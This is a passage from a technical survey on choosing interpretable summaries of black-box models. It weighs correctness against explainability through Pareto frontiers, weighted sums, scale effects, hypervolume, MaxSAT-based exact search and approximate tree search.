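        |                          .
  0.890 |                               C
        +----------------------------------
          0.61     0.70                0.90   correctness
```

The point x, directly above D, is a blend of 69% of A's scores and 31% of C's. Its total is the same blend of A's total and C's total, so it can't be higher than both. D has the same correctness as x but lower explainability, so D's total is lower than x's. Either A or C therefore has a higher total than D at every weight. D comes closest at w = 0.17, where A and C both total 0.892 and D totals 0.886.

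*ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point like D "unsupported". *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits the general result to Koski (1985) and to Das and Dennis (1997). If the whole frontier sags inwards, a weighted sum can return only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows.

*A Critical Review of Multi-Objective Optimization in Data Mining* (Freitas, 2004) gives an example from hiring. Three candidates score (9.5, 5), (7, 7) and (5, 9.5) on machine learning and statistics. Many employers might want the second, the only one with a good knowledge of both, but no weighted average ranks that candidate first. Multiplying the scores does, since 7 × 7 = 49 and 9.5 × 5 = 47.5. Freitas points out that an employer would only think of multiplying after seeing the candidates. Multiplication also doesn't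 help D. If the total is correctness to the power w times explainability to the power 1 − w, then for every w, either A or C still beats D.

The weighted Chebyshev method does find D. It takes each summary's shortfall from a perfect 1 on both scores, multiplies the shortfalls by the weights, and selects the summary whose larger result is smallest. At w = 0.2, D's two results are both 0.06, while the larger result is 0.078 for A, 0.088 for C and 0.232 for B. But *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) warns that this method can also return summaries that are not Pareto-optimal. For example, a diagram at (0.70, 0.93) would dominate D but only tie with it under this method, which ignores the smaller result.

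Most people would probably accept moving from D to C, which lowers explainability by 0.035 and raises correctness by 0.20, so never seeing D would matter little to them. D matters to someone who can't accept an explainability below 0.90, and they should state that as a limit rather than a weight.

### Limits and priorities

Torfah and colleagues note that most earlier tools limit the size of the summary and then optimise its correctness. With a minimum explainability of 0.90, only A and D qualify, and D ranks first because it is more correct.

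Every Pareto-optimal summary can be selected this way. If the minimum explainability is set to that of a Pareto-optimal summary D, no qualifying summary can be more correct than D, because it would then dominate D. Ties in correctness must go to the more explainable summary. Torfah and colleagues find all the Pareto-optimal points without trying every possible minimum, using a divide-and-conquer search described in the next section.

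Limits are also easy to state in ordinary units, such as "at most five nodes". But they can exclude a candidate that narrowly misses the limit and is much better on another measure. If the user lowered the minimum from 0.90 to 0.89, C would qualify and correctness would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore check the candidates that just miss it.

A related method ranks the scores by priority and uses the second only when two summaries are nearly tied on the first. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, argues that people find it easier to say that accuracy comes before size than to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They still have to decide what counts as a tie. Freitas mentions typical tolerances of 1% to 5% of a score's range. That range is wide enough to change the runway choice. With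 correctness first, B wins at a tolerance of 0.01, but at 0.05 B and C count as tied and C wins on explainability.

Comparing summaries in pairs can also lead in a circle. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and there is another diagram, E, with a correctness of 0.86 and an explainability of 0.92. C ties with B on correctness and beats it on explainability, and E beats C in the same way, but B beats E on correctness. Measuring the tolerance from the highest correctness available avoids the circle. The method then becomes an ordinary minimum on correctness, here 0.89, and C wins.

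### Changing the scale changes the winner

Squaring every explainability score doesn't change the diagrams' order of readability or which ones are Pareto-optimal, but it changes the winner at w = 0.2 from C to A.

| Diagram | Explainability | Total at w = 0.2 | Squared | Total at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.844 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.756 | 0.504 | 0.591 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.892 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
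| D | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.825 |

Squaring widens the gap in explainability between A and C from 0.06 to 0.11. This would distort the comparison if the original gap were known to be right, but nobody has shown that a diagram scoring 0.95 is exactly 0.06 more readable than one scoring 0.89. The score is calculated from node counts and preference weights, and a different formula could easily rank the diagrams in the same order with different gaps.

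Even routine normalisation can change the result. Rescaling each score so that the worst of the four diagrams gets 0 and the best gets 1 makes A win again at w = 0.2. Freitas's 2004 review discusses a formula by Cherkauer and Shavlik (1996) for choosing a set of variables. It gives three quarters of the weight to accuracy and one eighth to the size of the resulting tree divided by the number of training examples. Freitas points out that they could just as well have divided by the size of the largest tree found so far. For a 20-node tree, with 1,000 training examples and a largest tree of 40 nodes, the size penalty would be 0.0025 with the first divisor and 0.0625 with the second.

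Stretching a score evenly has the same effect as changing the weight, so it can never make D win, but stretching it unevenly can. For example, replacing correctness c with −1/c² keeps the diagrams in the same order but lifts D above the line from A to C, and D then wins at w = 0.04. Whether a summary is unsupported therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for the scores.

Weighted Chebyshev has the same weakness. At w = 0.2, squaring explainability changes its winner from D to A. Setting a minimum for explainability avoids this problem, as long as the user squares the minimum too. A minimum of 0.90 becomes 0.81, and D still wins.

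Another option is to choose the bend in the frontier, where further gains on one score start to bring much larger losses on the other. One way to find it is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the frontier and take the point furthest above it. This method needs no weight, and it gives C with or without squaring. But the bend can also move when the scale changes. Suppose a frontier runs from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0), with two points in between, X at (0.7, 0.9) and Y at (0.9, 0.6). Y is the bend, because it is 0.4 above the line and X is 0.3 above it. Squaring the second score moves the bend to X, which is then 0.21 above the line, compared with 0.16 for Y.

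### Comparing frontiers by area

Researchers comparing methods often have a frontier from each and want to summarise each frontier in one number. Many use hypervolume. For two scores, this is the area of all the score pairs that some point on the frontier matches or beats on both scores, down to a chosen reference point. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) uses hypervolume to compare frontiers of accuracy and complexity, but also reports some results for the simpler models alone, because the area doesn't show where on the frontier one method is ahead.

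*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives three reasons to prefer a larger area. It indicates a wider range of trade-offs, it often means the frontier is closer to the true one, and a frontier that dominates another always has the larger area. Unlike a weighted sum, hypervolume also counts points like D. With the reference point at (0, 0), A, B and C cover an area of 0.866, and D adds 0.003.

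When neither frontier dominates the other, the result can depend on the reference point. For example, one method might find A and D while another finds only B.

| Reference point | A and D | B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| (0, 0), explainability squared | 0.628 | 0.474 |
| (0.577, 0.686) | 0.030 | 0.009 |

The last row uses a common rule from *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which sets the reference point a tenth of the range below the worst value on each score. B goes from a narrow lead to a threefold deficit because it has the lowest explainability of the three and the new reference point is only just below that value.

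*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) notes that stretching a score evenly multiplies every area by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking of methods. This holds only if the reference point is rescaled with the scores. Uneven changes such as squaring can change the ranking, as the second row shows. Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022) warn in *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that hypervolume can mislead because it is sensitive to scale. A paper that reports hypervolume should at least state the reference point and plot the frontiers.

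### Average ranks and the case of CORTEX

Ranks solve the problem of scale, since squaring a score doesn't change the order. But they discard the size of the gaps between scores, and with only two scores, average ranks can't distinguish between Pareto-optimal summaries. The three diagrams rank B, C, A on correctness and A, C, B on explainability, so each has an average rank of 2. The average ranks are equal on any frontier without tied scores, because the order on one score is the reverse of the order on the other.

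Adding a worse diagram breaks the tie, but the winner depends on which one is added. If the extra diagram is at (0.85, 0.80), which only C dominates, C has the best average rank. If it is at (0.92, 0.70), which only B dominates, B does. No sensible user would pick either extra diagram. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, found a similar problem with a common statistical test based on average ranks. Whether the difference between two algorithms is significant can depend on which other algorithms are in the experiment. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared.

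With more than two measures, the choice of measures also acts as a set of weights. Kopanja and colleagues compared CORTEX, their own method, with an ordinary decision tree and four older methods. CORTEX builds a tree that treats mistakes on rare classes as more costly. They used neural networks trained on eight data sets, repeated everything 100 times, and ranked the methods on six measures:

- completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover
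- label accuracy, which they call correctness
- fidelity
- robustness, meaning how rarely the rules' outputs change when noise is added to the inputs
- number of rules
- average rule length

Kopanja and colleagues then added up the ranks. CORTEX and the ordinary tree did well on every data set except the mushroom data, where an older method called C4.5-PANE came first. The researchers conclude that CORTEX balances the measures well.

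The table below shows average ranks out of six (lower is better), recalculated from the average results that Kopanja and colleagues published for networks with two hidden layers. The researchers ranked each run separately, so their totals may differ slightly from these.

| Measure | CORTEX | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| Label accuracy | 2.56 | 1.19 |
| Fidelity | 2.63 | 1.06 |
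| Robustness | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Number of rules | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| Average rule length | 2.75 | 3.63 |
| All six, equally weighted | 2.83 | 2.70 |
| Half for the first four, half for the two size measures | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Fidelity and number of rules only | 2.38 | 2.09 |

Giving all six measures equal weight gives size a third of the total, because two of the six concern size. That share depends on how many measures of each kind the researchers included, not on a judgement about how much readability should count. The ordinary tree wins with these weights, but CORTEX wins once size gets more than about 42%.

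Two of the other measures, fidelity and label accuracy, also overlap. Kopanja and colleagues built the summaries from the test data, and the ordinary tree's fidelity is 1.000 on all eight data sets. A tree that copies the network on every test input must also have the network's label accuracy, and the two accuracies match to three decimal places on every data set. The tree's inflated in-sample fidelity therefore counts twice. This also weakens the tree's win in the last row of the table.

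Average ranks can be badly misleading, as they were on the mushroom data. REFNE, one of the older methods, produced no rules at all. An empty rule set has the fewest and shortest rules, and its outputs never change when noise is added, so REFNE came first on both size measures and tied for first on robustness. Its average rank over the six measures was 3.67, better than the 4.00 of TREPAN, which matched the network on 98.8% of inputs. Requiring a minimum fidelity would have excluded the empty set.

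Vilone and Longo (2021) reached a more cautious conclusion in an earlier study, *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, which compared five rule extractors on 15 data sets with eight measures. They found too little evidence to call any method superior, and recommended using the measures to identify each method's strengths and weaknesses.

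### One number or two

One argument for combining the scores is that someone usually has to choose a single summary. A program that tests thousands of settings overnight can't wait for a person to judge each trade-off, and a league table has to put methods in order. People who choose without setting a weight still make a trade-off. Anyone who picks C over A accepts a loss of 0.06 in explainability for a gain of 0.29 in correctness. Fixing the formula in advance also protects against abuse. Otherwise, a bank could look at every summary, choose one that leaves out an embarrassing variable, and then claim it had the best balance.

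But a formula is useful only if its weights are well chosen. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, scored five kinds of explanation for a bank's fraud detector, with 40% of the weight on compliance, 40% on users and 20% on developers. Rule extraction came first with 3.90 out of 5. SHAP, which divides a single output into contributions from each variable, scored 3.82, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would reverse the output, scored 3.80. With equal weights, SHAP would have come first with 3.97 and rule extraction second with 3.89. When Mestre and colleagues divided the scores by a measure of the computing resources required, SHAP came first and rule extraction last. They call their weights first-order approximations and leave a sensitivity analysis to future work. They recommend using all three methods for different purposes,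 which is more sensible than choosing one because it leads by 0.08.

Torfah and colleagues argue for showing the user every Pareto-optimal summary, because explainability scores often only approximate what a user prefers. Someone who sees the summaries can consider things the score leaves out, such as whether a pilot will know the cloud type in time to use it. Their choice is also better informed, since, as Freitas has argued since 2004, people who set weights in advance do so before they know what trade-offs are available. Liu (2025), in *MOSS*, takes the same approach to a different pair of goals, computing the frontier between accuracy and stability for small rule sets so that a practitioner can choose from it.

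Freitas (2024) fairly objects that users may struggle to choose from a very large set of summaries, much of which may not interest them. This is a bigger problem with many objectives, because one summary is then less likely to dominate another. With two scores, the frontiers that Torfah and colleagues found had between three and seven points, and anyone who will rely on a summary has time to look at seven small diagrams.

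When the process has to be automatic, a limit in ordinary units is safer than a weighted sum, because it can reach every Pareto-optimal summary and doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled. Anyone who has to use a weighted sum should publish the range of weights over which the winner stays the same. C wins at weights from 0.17 to 0.82, which is reassuring, although squaring the explainability scores would change that range to 0.28 to 0.88. They should also show the summaries on either side of the winner, which a different weight would have selected.

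## Finding every best trade-off with a constraint solver

Seven decision nodes with up to six branches each can form far too many diagrams to score one at a time. To find the Pareto-optimal diagrams, Torfah and colleagues describe the permitted diagrams in logical clauses and search them with a general-purpose solver for weighted maximum satisfiability (weighted MaxSAT).

### Hard and soft clauses

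A MaxSAT problem consists of true/false variables and clauses. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "x is true or y is false", and is satisfied if at least one condition holds. Each clause is either hard or soft, and each soft clause has a weight. The solver looks for values of the variables that satisfy every hard clause and maximise the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses.

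For example, suppose a bank's model gives these outputs for five applicants:

| Applicant | Age | Income | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 30 | under 6,000 | deny |
| 2 | under 30 | 6,000 or more | deny |
| 3 | 30 or over | under 6,000 | deny |
| 4 and 5 | 30 or over | 6,000 or more | approve |

A summary diagram may have one or two nodes, each testing age or income. The hard clauses allow only valid diagrams of this kind. The soft clauses are worth 1 for each applicant for whom the diagram reproduces the model's output, 0.5 for an unused node, 0.3 for a node that tests income and 0.1 for a node that tests age.

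| Diagram | Applicants matched | Unused node | Variables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Income only | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Age, then income | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The two-node diagram ties for the best score with a version that tests income first. If an unused node were worth 1.5, the income test alone would have the best score, 5.8.

A MaxSAT solver repeatedly calls a simpler program, a SAT solver, instead of listing the candidates like this. The SAT solver determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a given set of clauses. Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *From Single-Objective to Bi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability Solving*, describe two common strategies. One starts with any valid solution and searches for better ones until the SAT solver proves that none exists. The other starts by requiring every soft clause to hold, and gives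 up as little weight as possible each time the SAT solver proves that some of them conflict. RC2, the solver that Torfah and colleagues used, follows the second strategy.

### Turning a diagram into clauses

To encode the permitted diagrams, Torfah and colleagues number the decision nodes and make node 1 the root. One set of variables determines which test each node uses, and hard clauses require exactly one test per node. Another set determines where each branch leads. A branch can only go to a higher-numbered node or to an output, so no path can loop. Two branches may go to the same node, which makes the result a diagram instead of a tree.

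The next clauses trace each sample's path. Each pair of a sample and a node has a variable that is true if the sample, starting from that node, would reach the black-box model's output. Suppose the runway module outputs "no alert" at 9am, under dark clouds, with the aircraft 1 metre from the centreline. The "no alert" leaf matches this sample, but the "alert" leaf doesn't. A node that tests position matches the sample if its branch for 0.5 to 2.5 metres leads to a matching leaf or node, and the same rule applies at each node up to the root. With seven nodes and 333 samples, this takes 2,331 variables. Hard clauses tie them to the diagram, so the solver can't count a match that the diagram doesn't produce.

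The correctness score then needs only one soft clause per sample, which holds if the root matches that sample. The score measures fidelity if every clause has a weight of 1, and unequal weights make some samples count for more.

Explainability has a soft clause for each node that might go unused, meaning no path from the root reaches it. It also has one for each combination of a used node and a test, weighted by the user's preference for that test. The root always counts as used, so every diagram has at least one test.

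Torfah and colleagues point out that trees, rule lists and rule sets of limited size can be encoded in the same way. Other scores can also be encoded if a circuit working with a fixed number of bits can calculate them.

### Why the highest total is Pareto-optimal

The published proof that the solver's answer is Pareto-optimal contains a slip, the claim that no diagram is more correct or more explainable than the one with the highest total. Among the runway diagrams, C has the highest total (0.90 + 0.89 = 1.79), but B is more correct and A is more explainable.

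No rival dominates the winner, because a rival that did would have a higher total. The theorem is therefore still true, as long as both scores have positive weights.

### Searching one interval at a time

One run of the solver gives one diagram. To find the rest, Torfah and colleagues restrict explainability to an interval and run the solver again. Once they have a diagram with explainability e, any other point on the frontier must trade correctness for explainability or the reverse. The algorithm therefore searches the scores below e and above e separately, and splits an interval again whenever it finds a diagram there.

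Extra hard clauses enforce the interval by adding up the explainability weights in binary and comparing the sum with the two limits. Limiting correctness instead would also work, but it would take many more clauses because the sum would cover hundreds of samples rather than a few nodes.

Each interval also has a correctness threshold, the highest correctness of any diagram more explainable than the interval allows. A diagram in the interval that does not exceed this threshold is dominated, because a more explainable diagram is at least as correct.

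The table traces the algorithm on A, B, C, the invented diagram D (0.70, 0.925), which no weighted sum can select, and a dominated diagram, F (0.80, 0.80). The trace assumes that the class contains only these five diagrams and that the solver adds the two scores with equal weight. Torfah and colleagues use scores with two decimal places, but D's second score has three, so the intervals here move in steps of 0.001.

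| Search | Explainability | Correctness to beat | Highest total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | C, 1.79 | keep C |
| 2 | 0 to 0.889 | 0.90 | B, 1.65 | keep B |
| 3 | 0.891 to 1 | 0 | D, 1.625 | keep D |
| 4 | 0 to 0.709 | 0.94 | none | empty |
| 5 | 0.711 to 0.889 | 0.90 | F, 1.60 | discard F |
| 6 | 0.891 to 0.924 | 0.70 | none | empty |
| 7 | 0.926 to 1 | 0 | A, 1.56 | keep A |
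| 8 | 0.711 to 0.799 | 0.90 | none | empty |
| 9 | 0.926 to 0.949 | 0.61 | none | empty |
| 10 | 0.951 to 1 | 0 | none | empty |

Search 3 finds D because the interval excludes C, and D's total of 1.625 is higher than A's 1.56. If the weights had given A the higher total, the algorithm would have kept A first and then found D in the interval below it.

In search 5, F has a correctness of 0.80, which is lower than the 0.90 of C, the diagram just above the interval. The algorithm discards F and skips the explainability scores between F and C. Any diagram there would be more explainable than F, so it must be less correct, since otherwise its total would have been higher than F's. C therefore dominates any such diagram as well as F.

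Different weights change the order in which the solver finds the diagrams, but not the final list. If a single sample outweighed the whole explainability score, the solver would find B first, then C, D and A. A user who likes C but wants a more faithful diagram can also limit the search to the interval below it.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Torfah and colleagues prove that every diagram the algorithm returns is Pareto-optimal, which they call soundness. They also prove completeness, which means that the list contains exactly one diagram for each score pair on the frontier.

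Their soundness proof explains why a diagram that fails to beat the required correctness is dominated, but gives less of the argument for why one that succeeds is not dominated. Diagrams above the interval cannot dominate a successful one because they are less correct, those inside cannot because it has the highest total there, and those below cannot because they are less explainable.

The algorithm is guaranteed to find every best trade-off only if explainability has a finite number of possible values and the solver finishes every search. Each diagram the solver finds removes at least one of those values from the intervals still to search, so the algorithm must eventually stop. If the user stops it early, the diagrams kept so far are still Pareto-optimal, but others may be missing.

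A third guarantee, which Torfah and colleagues call universality, covers every formula that combines the two scores and rises when one score rises and the other doesn't fall. If such a formula ranks a diagram first, the list contains a diagram with the same two scores. These formulas include every weighted sum with positive weights, and also formulas under which D wins. Someone who has the list can therefore try any number of such formulas without running the solver again.

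All three guarantees hold only for the sampled inputs, the permitted tests and the rounded scores. They also assume that the solver has no bugs, which matters because a user can check a diagram's scores but can't easily check that no better diagram exists. *Certifying Pareto Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) addresses this by having a multi-objective solver write a proof that a separate program can check. Writing the proofs added 14% to 29% to the average running time, depending on the algorithm, which seems acceptable because the guarantee is the reason to use an exact method.

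### Running times on three black boxes

Torfah and colleagues timed the algorithm on their runway, bank-loan and theorem-prover benchmarks. They allowed up to seven decision nodes and used a quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory. For each benchmark, the larger sample comes from the tighter tolerance.

| Benchmark | Samples | Points explored | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 338 | 20 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
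| Theorem prover | 703 | 28 | 3.6 s | 18 s |
| Runway | 333 | 25 | 5.7 s | 389 s |
| Runway | 555 | 26 | 11 s | 617 s |
| Bank loan | 365 | 27 | 9.0 s | 388 s |
| Bank loan | 608 | 27 | 18 s | 1,299 s |

Most searches were quick, but the slowest took almost 22 minutes. The number of clauses grows in proportion to the number of samples, but solving time grew faster. On the bank-loan benchmark, 1.7 times as many samples doubled the median time and more than tripled the longest. Merging samples that no permitted diagram can tell apart would help. For the runway, this leaves at most 144 weighted cases.

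The solver took less than a second to show that an interval was empty, because it could do so from the node counts and preference weights without using the black-box model's outputs. A diagram doesn't have to match the samples, so an interval is empty only if no diagram has an explainability score in that range.

Many searches find diagrams that don't make the final list. The algorithm adds two new intervals to search for each diagram it keeps and one for each diagram it discards. If the 25 points explored in the smaller runway run include the empty intervals, then seven searches found frontier points, ten found dominated diagrams and eight found nothing.

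The bank-loan benchmark also shows how much the results depend on the permitted tests. Torfah and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 invented applicants. Most applicants aged 18 to 29 were denied, as were most of those aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income below $6,000. But the permitted age test divides applicants at 35 and 60. No diagram in the class can treat a 28-year-old and a 32-year-old differently if their other details are the same, although the network probably does when both earn $7,000. With divisions at 30 and 50, a two-node diagram could express the whole pattern in the training data. The solver finds the best diagrams in the permitted class, but its results don't show whether a diagram outside that class would be much better.

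A possible remedy is to offer the solver several ways of dividing the same variable, as the theorem-prover benchmark does. Its six tests divide only two variables, the average length of the formula's clauses and the share of clauses that contain a single term. The solver chooses the division that works best at each node. Offering several age divisions in the bank case would enlarge the class but require relatively few extra queries.

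### Learners that return one point per run

Torfah and colleagues compared their results with those of MinDS, a tool from *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020). MinDS learns unordered rule sets by minimising the number of errors plus a penalty for size, so each run returns one rule set for one penalty. They ran it with 15 penalties on the same samples. Its median times were between 0.7 and 9.7 seconds, but its longest run took 758 seconds, so its solving times also vary widely.

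Some of the rule sets gave the same outputs as Pareto-optimal diagrams, but some diagrams had no matching rule set at any of the 15 penalties. Torfah and colleagues use this to argue for exploring the whole frontier. However, the two tools search different classes and measure size differently, which weakens the comparison. A diagram could lack a matching rule set because of either difference, because of gaps between the penalties, or because it is a point like D that no weighted sum can reach.

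They also argue that varying the weights can't recover the frontier because there are infinitely many weights to try, but a user needs to try only some of them. After finding the two ends of the frontier, the user can try the weight at which the ends tie, see whether anything beats both, and repeat this between each pair of neighbours. Five runs would be enough to find A, B and C and confirm that no other weight gives a new winner. The real obstacle is that no number of runs would find D.

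Most exact learners work like MinDS. They are usually used to predict true labels, but Vidal and Ferry point out that they can also produce summaries if the user replaces those labels with the black-box model's outputs. The tree learners OSDT and its successor GOSDT minimise the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects errors on more than 1% of inputs. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) tries GOSDT with five penalties between 0.0001 and 0.01 under a one-hour time limit, so it could find at most five frontier points. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) gains speed by optimising the upper levels of the tree and building the lower ones greedily, but it still uses one penalty per run.

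*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) present methods that look for every tree whose combined score is close to the best. These trees form a Rashomon set, which is useful for finding alternatives to one tree but is not a frontier. The PRAXIS paper's example trees are within 3% of the best combined score at a single leaf penalty. With equal weights, a 3% margin on the runway diagrams would include C but neither A nor B. It could also include dominated diagrams that are almost as good as C.

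### Other ways to compute a whole frontier

BiOptSat, an algorithm developed by Jabs and colleagues, moves along the frontier from one end to the other. For rule learning, it finds the smallest possible rule and then the lowest error at that size. Next it requires a lower error, finds the smallest rule that achieves it, and continues until the error can't be reduced further. On the runway diagrams, it would find A, D, C and B in that order, without having to discard F.

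Jabs and colleagues tested the method on 371 rule-learning problems from 24 data sets, with 50 to 10,000 examples each. It found every best trade-off between size and error for 222 of the problems within 90 minutes each. The rules predicted true labels, but the calculation would be the same for a black-box model's outputs.

For trees, dynamic programming is a promising alternative. The two branches below a test receive different inputs, so their errors and leaves can be added together. Suppose the best trees for the left branch have 10 errors with one leaf or 4 errors with two, and those for the right branch have 8 errors with one leaf or 3 with two. Combining them gives four possibilities:

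| Left leaves | Right leaves | Total leaves | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The tree with three leaves and 13 errors is dominated, and the other three form the frontier for this test. The algorithm repeats the calculation for every permitted test and merges the results.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) uses this approach to compute the complete frontier for trees of limited depth. Its trees divide people who received an unfavourable decision into groups and recommend one change to each group. Each tree is scored on how much effort the changes take and how often they fail to reverse the decision. Fidelity and leaf counts add up across branches in the same way, so the approach should also work for summaries of black-box models. It would be harder to use for decision diagrams,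 because branches that rejoin share nodes, so the algorithm can't optimise each branch separately.

An exact frontier is much easier to compute for a narrower class of trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (2025) starts with a single large tree and finds the fewest errors possible for every number of nodes removed. On some data sets, this method could remove more nodes than standard pruning methods without losing much accuracy. But the frontier contains only pruned versions of the original tree, so it would miss a better tree with a different root.

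*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* selects rules from an ensemble at a range of sizes, which gives a similar sequence of trade-offs. In an example with 500 trees, accuracy on unseen data rose sharply up to 16 rules. A user who had asked only for five rules would not have seen how much accuracy improved with more.

*Knowledge Refinement via Rule Selection* (2019) studies how to choose rules from a given collection. The frontier of size against error is never very long in this problem, because both scores are counts. The main difficulty is confirming that even a single pair of scores is on the frontier. This requires showing that some selection of rules achieves the pair and that no selection beats it, and no known algorithm does this quickly in every case.

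Solver encodings also become large. According to *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021), earlier encodings of rule sets grew with the product of the rule set's size, the number of examples and the number of variables. The paper's own method first generates individual rules and then selects a set that covers the examples, which replaces one very hard problem with many easier ones. Joshi and colleagues instead find trees with a faster search, then use the solver only to check for better trees with similar scores.

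## Approximating the frontier on larger problems

The three benchmarks that Torfah and colleagues solved exactly have only two, three and four input variables. With more variables, an exact search can run for a long time and return nothing. Other methods give up some or all of the guarantee to return useful summaries in a reasonable time.

### Why exact search stalls

Each added variable multiplies the number of possible trees. There are 243 ways to assign three variables to the five decision nodes of a tree, and 32,768 ways to assign eight. The number grows even faster with continuous variables, because each possible cut-off counts as a separate yes/no test. According to *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, 20 such tests allow about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four. The same calculation for 40 tests gives about 5.5 × 10^23.

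Exact methods avoid examining these trees one by one. Dynamic programming, for example, solves each region of the input space only once, but the number of regions also grows quickly as tests are added. In trees up to five tests deep, 20 yes/no tests define about 580,000 regions, and 200 tests define about 82 billion.

The number of sampled inputs is less of an obstacle. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues report in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) that early exact methods could handle a few hundred examples, while the best dynamic programming methods now handle hundreds of thousands. More examples can still slow the search indirectly if they lead the user to add more cut-offs. *MurTree* (2020) uses dynamic programming to find the best tree for every number of decision nodes from 1 to 15, which amounts to a frontier of size against error. It does this for trees up to four tests deep,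 and the running time rises sharply at depth five.

Stopping an exact search early often gives poor results. Kiossou, Nijssen and Schaus (2025), in *A Generic Complete Anytime Beam Search for Optimal Decision Tree*, explain that many exact methods search unevenly and may have spent most of their time on one part of the search space when stopped. Their method first tries trees that depart only a few times from a simple heuristic's choices, then allows more departures. It finds good trees sooner and still finds the best one if it runs to the end.

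RC2, the solver that Torfah and colleagues used, relaxes its requirements until a diagram can meet them, so the first diagram it finds in a search is also the final answer to that search. If time runs out during the first search, the user gets no diagram.

A greedy tree learner, which picks one test at a time and never revisits it, is fast enough for almost any problem. But its trees can be much larger than necessary, and extra queries to the model don't fix this. In experiments on predicting true labels, van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees with a depth limit failed to recover the best tree even as the data increased. Without a limit, greedy trees were at least as accurate as the best tree but always larger.

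### Growing trees and keeping the undominated ones

Joshi and colleagues split the work into a fast search for good trees and a slower check of each one. The search builds trees from the root. It starts with one empty slot and fills it with an output or a test, and each test opens a new slot for every branch. Eight steps produce a tree that gives the same outputs as diagram C from the runway example. Here are some of them:

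```
?
position [?, ?, ?, ?]
position [no alert, ?, ?, ?]
position [no alert, time [?, ?, ?], ?, ?]
...
position [no alert, time [no alert, alert, alert], alert, alert]
```

Joshi and colleagues always fill the first empty slot. When they allowed any slot, the number of options at each step became very large. The restriction doesn't exclude any trees, because the order of filling doesn't affect the finished tree.

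A partial tree can't be scored directly, so the algorithm uses multi-objective Monte Carlo tree search (Wang and Sebag, 2012) to estimate which partial trees are promising. It fills the remaining slots at random, scores the finished tree, and credits the result to every step that led to it. It returns more often to partial trees that have led to good results, but also gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Each partial tree gets an optimistic estimate of both scores, and the algorithm favours those whose estimates would add the most hypervolume to the trees already found. At first it considers only a few options at each step, then adds more as visits accumulate.

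The algorithm keeps a list of the undominated trees it has found so far. A tree leaves the list only when a new one matches or beats it on both scores, so the list never gets worse. However, the search doesn't show how much better the list could get.

### Checking a small window around each tree

In the second phase, a SAT solver checks each tree on the list. It looks for a tree that dominates the candidate but is only slightly better. "Slightly" is defined by two limits, δc for correctness and δe for explainability. A tree g with correctness C(g) and explainability E(g) is locally Pareto-optimal if the class contains no tree g′ that dominates g and also satisfies

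```
C(g′) ≤ C(g) + δc   and   E(g′) ≤ E(g) + δe
```

If the solver finds such a tree, that tree replaces the candidate and the check restarts around it. If the solver proves that no such tree exists, the candidate is verified. Candidates still unchecked when time runs out stay in the results without a guarantee. Joshi and colleagues set δc to the equivalent of ten sampled inputs (0.023 for the runway) and δe to 5 points.

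A tree can pass this check and still be dominated. Suppose a class contains only trees with a single test, on either age or income, and each test divides 100 applicants into two groups of 50. A tree can assign "approve" or "deny" to its two branches in four ways, which makes eight trees. Suppose they match a bank's model on these numbers of applicants:

| Test | Best outputs | "Deny" for all | "Approve" for all | Best outputs reversed |
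|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Income | 90 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

All eight trees have one node and, if the variables have equal weights, the same explainability. The best age tree has a correctness of 0.60. If δc is 0.10, the solver looks for a tree with a correctness above 0.60 and no higher than 0.70. It finds none, so the age tree is locally Pareto-optimal. But the best income tree is the same size and has a correctness of 0.90, so it dominates the age tree. The solver misses it because 0.90 is above the range it searches.

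With δc at 0.30, the solver would have found the income tree. If both limits exceed the full range of the scores, a tree that passes the check is Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense, but the solver has to rule out far more trees.

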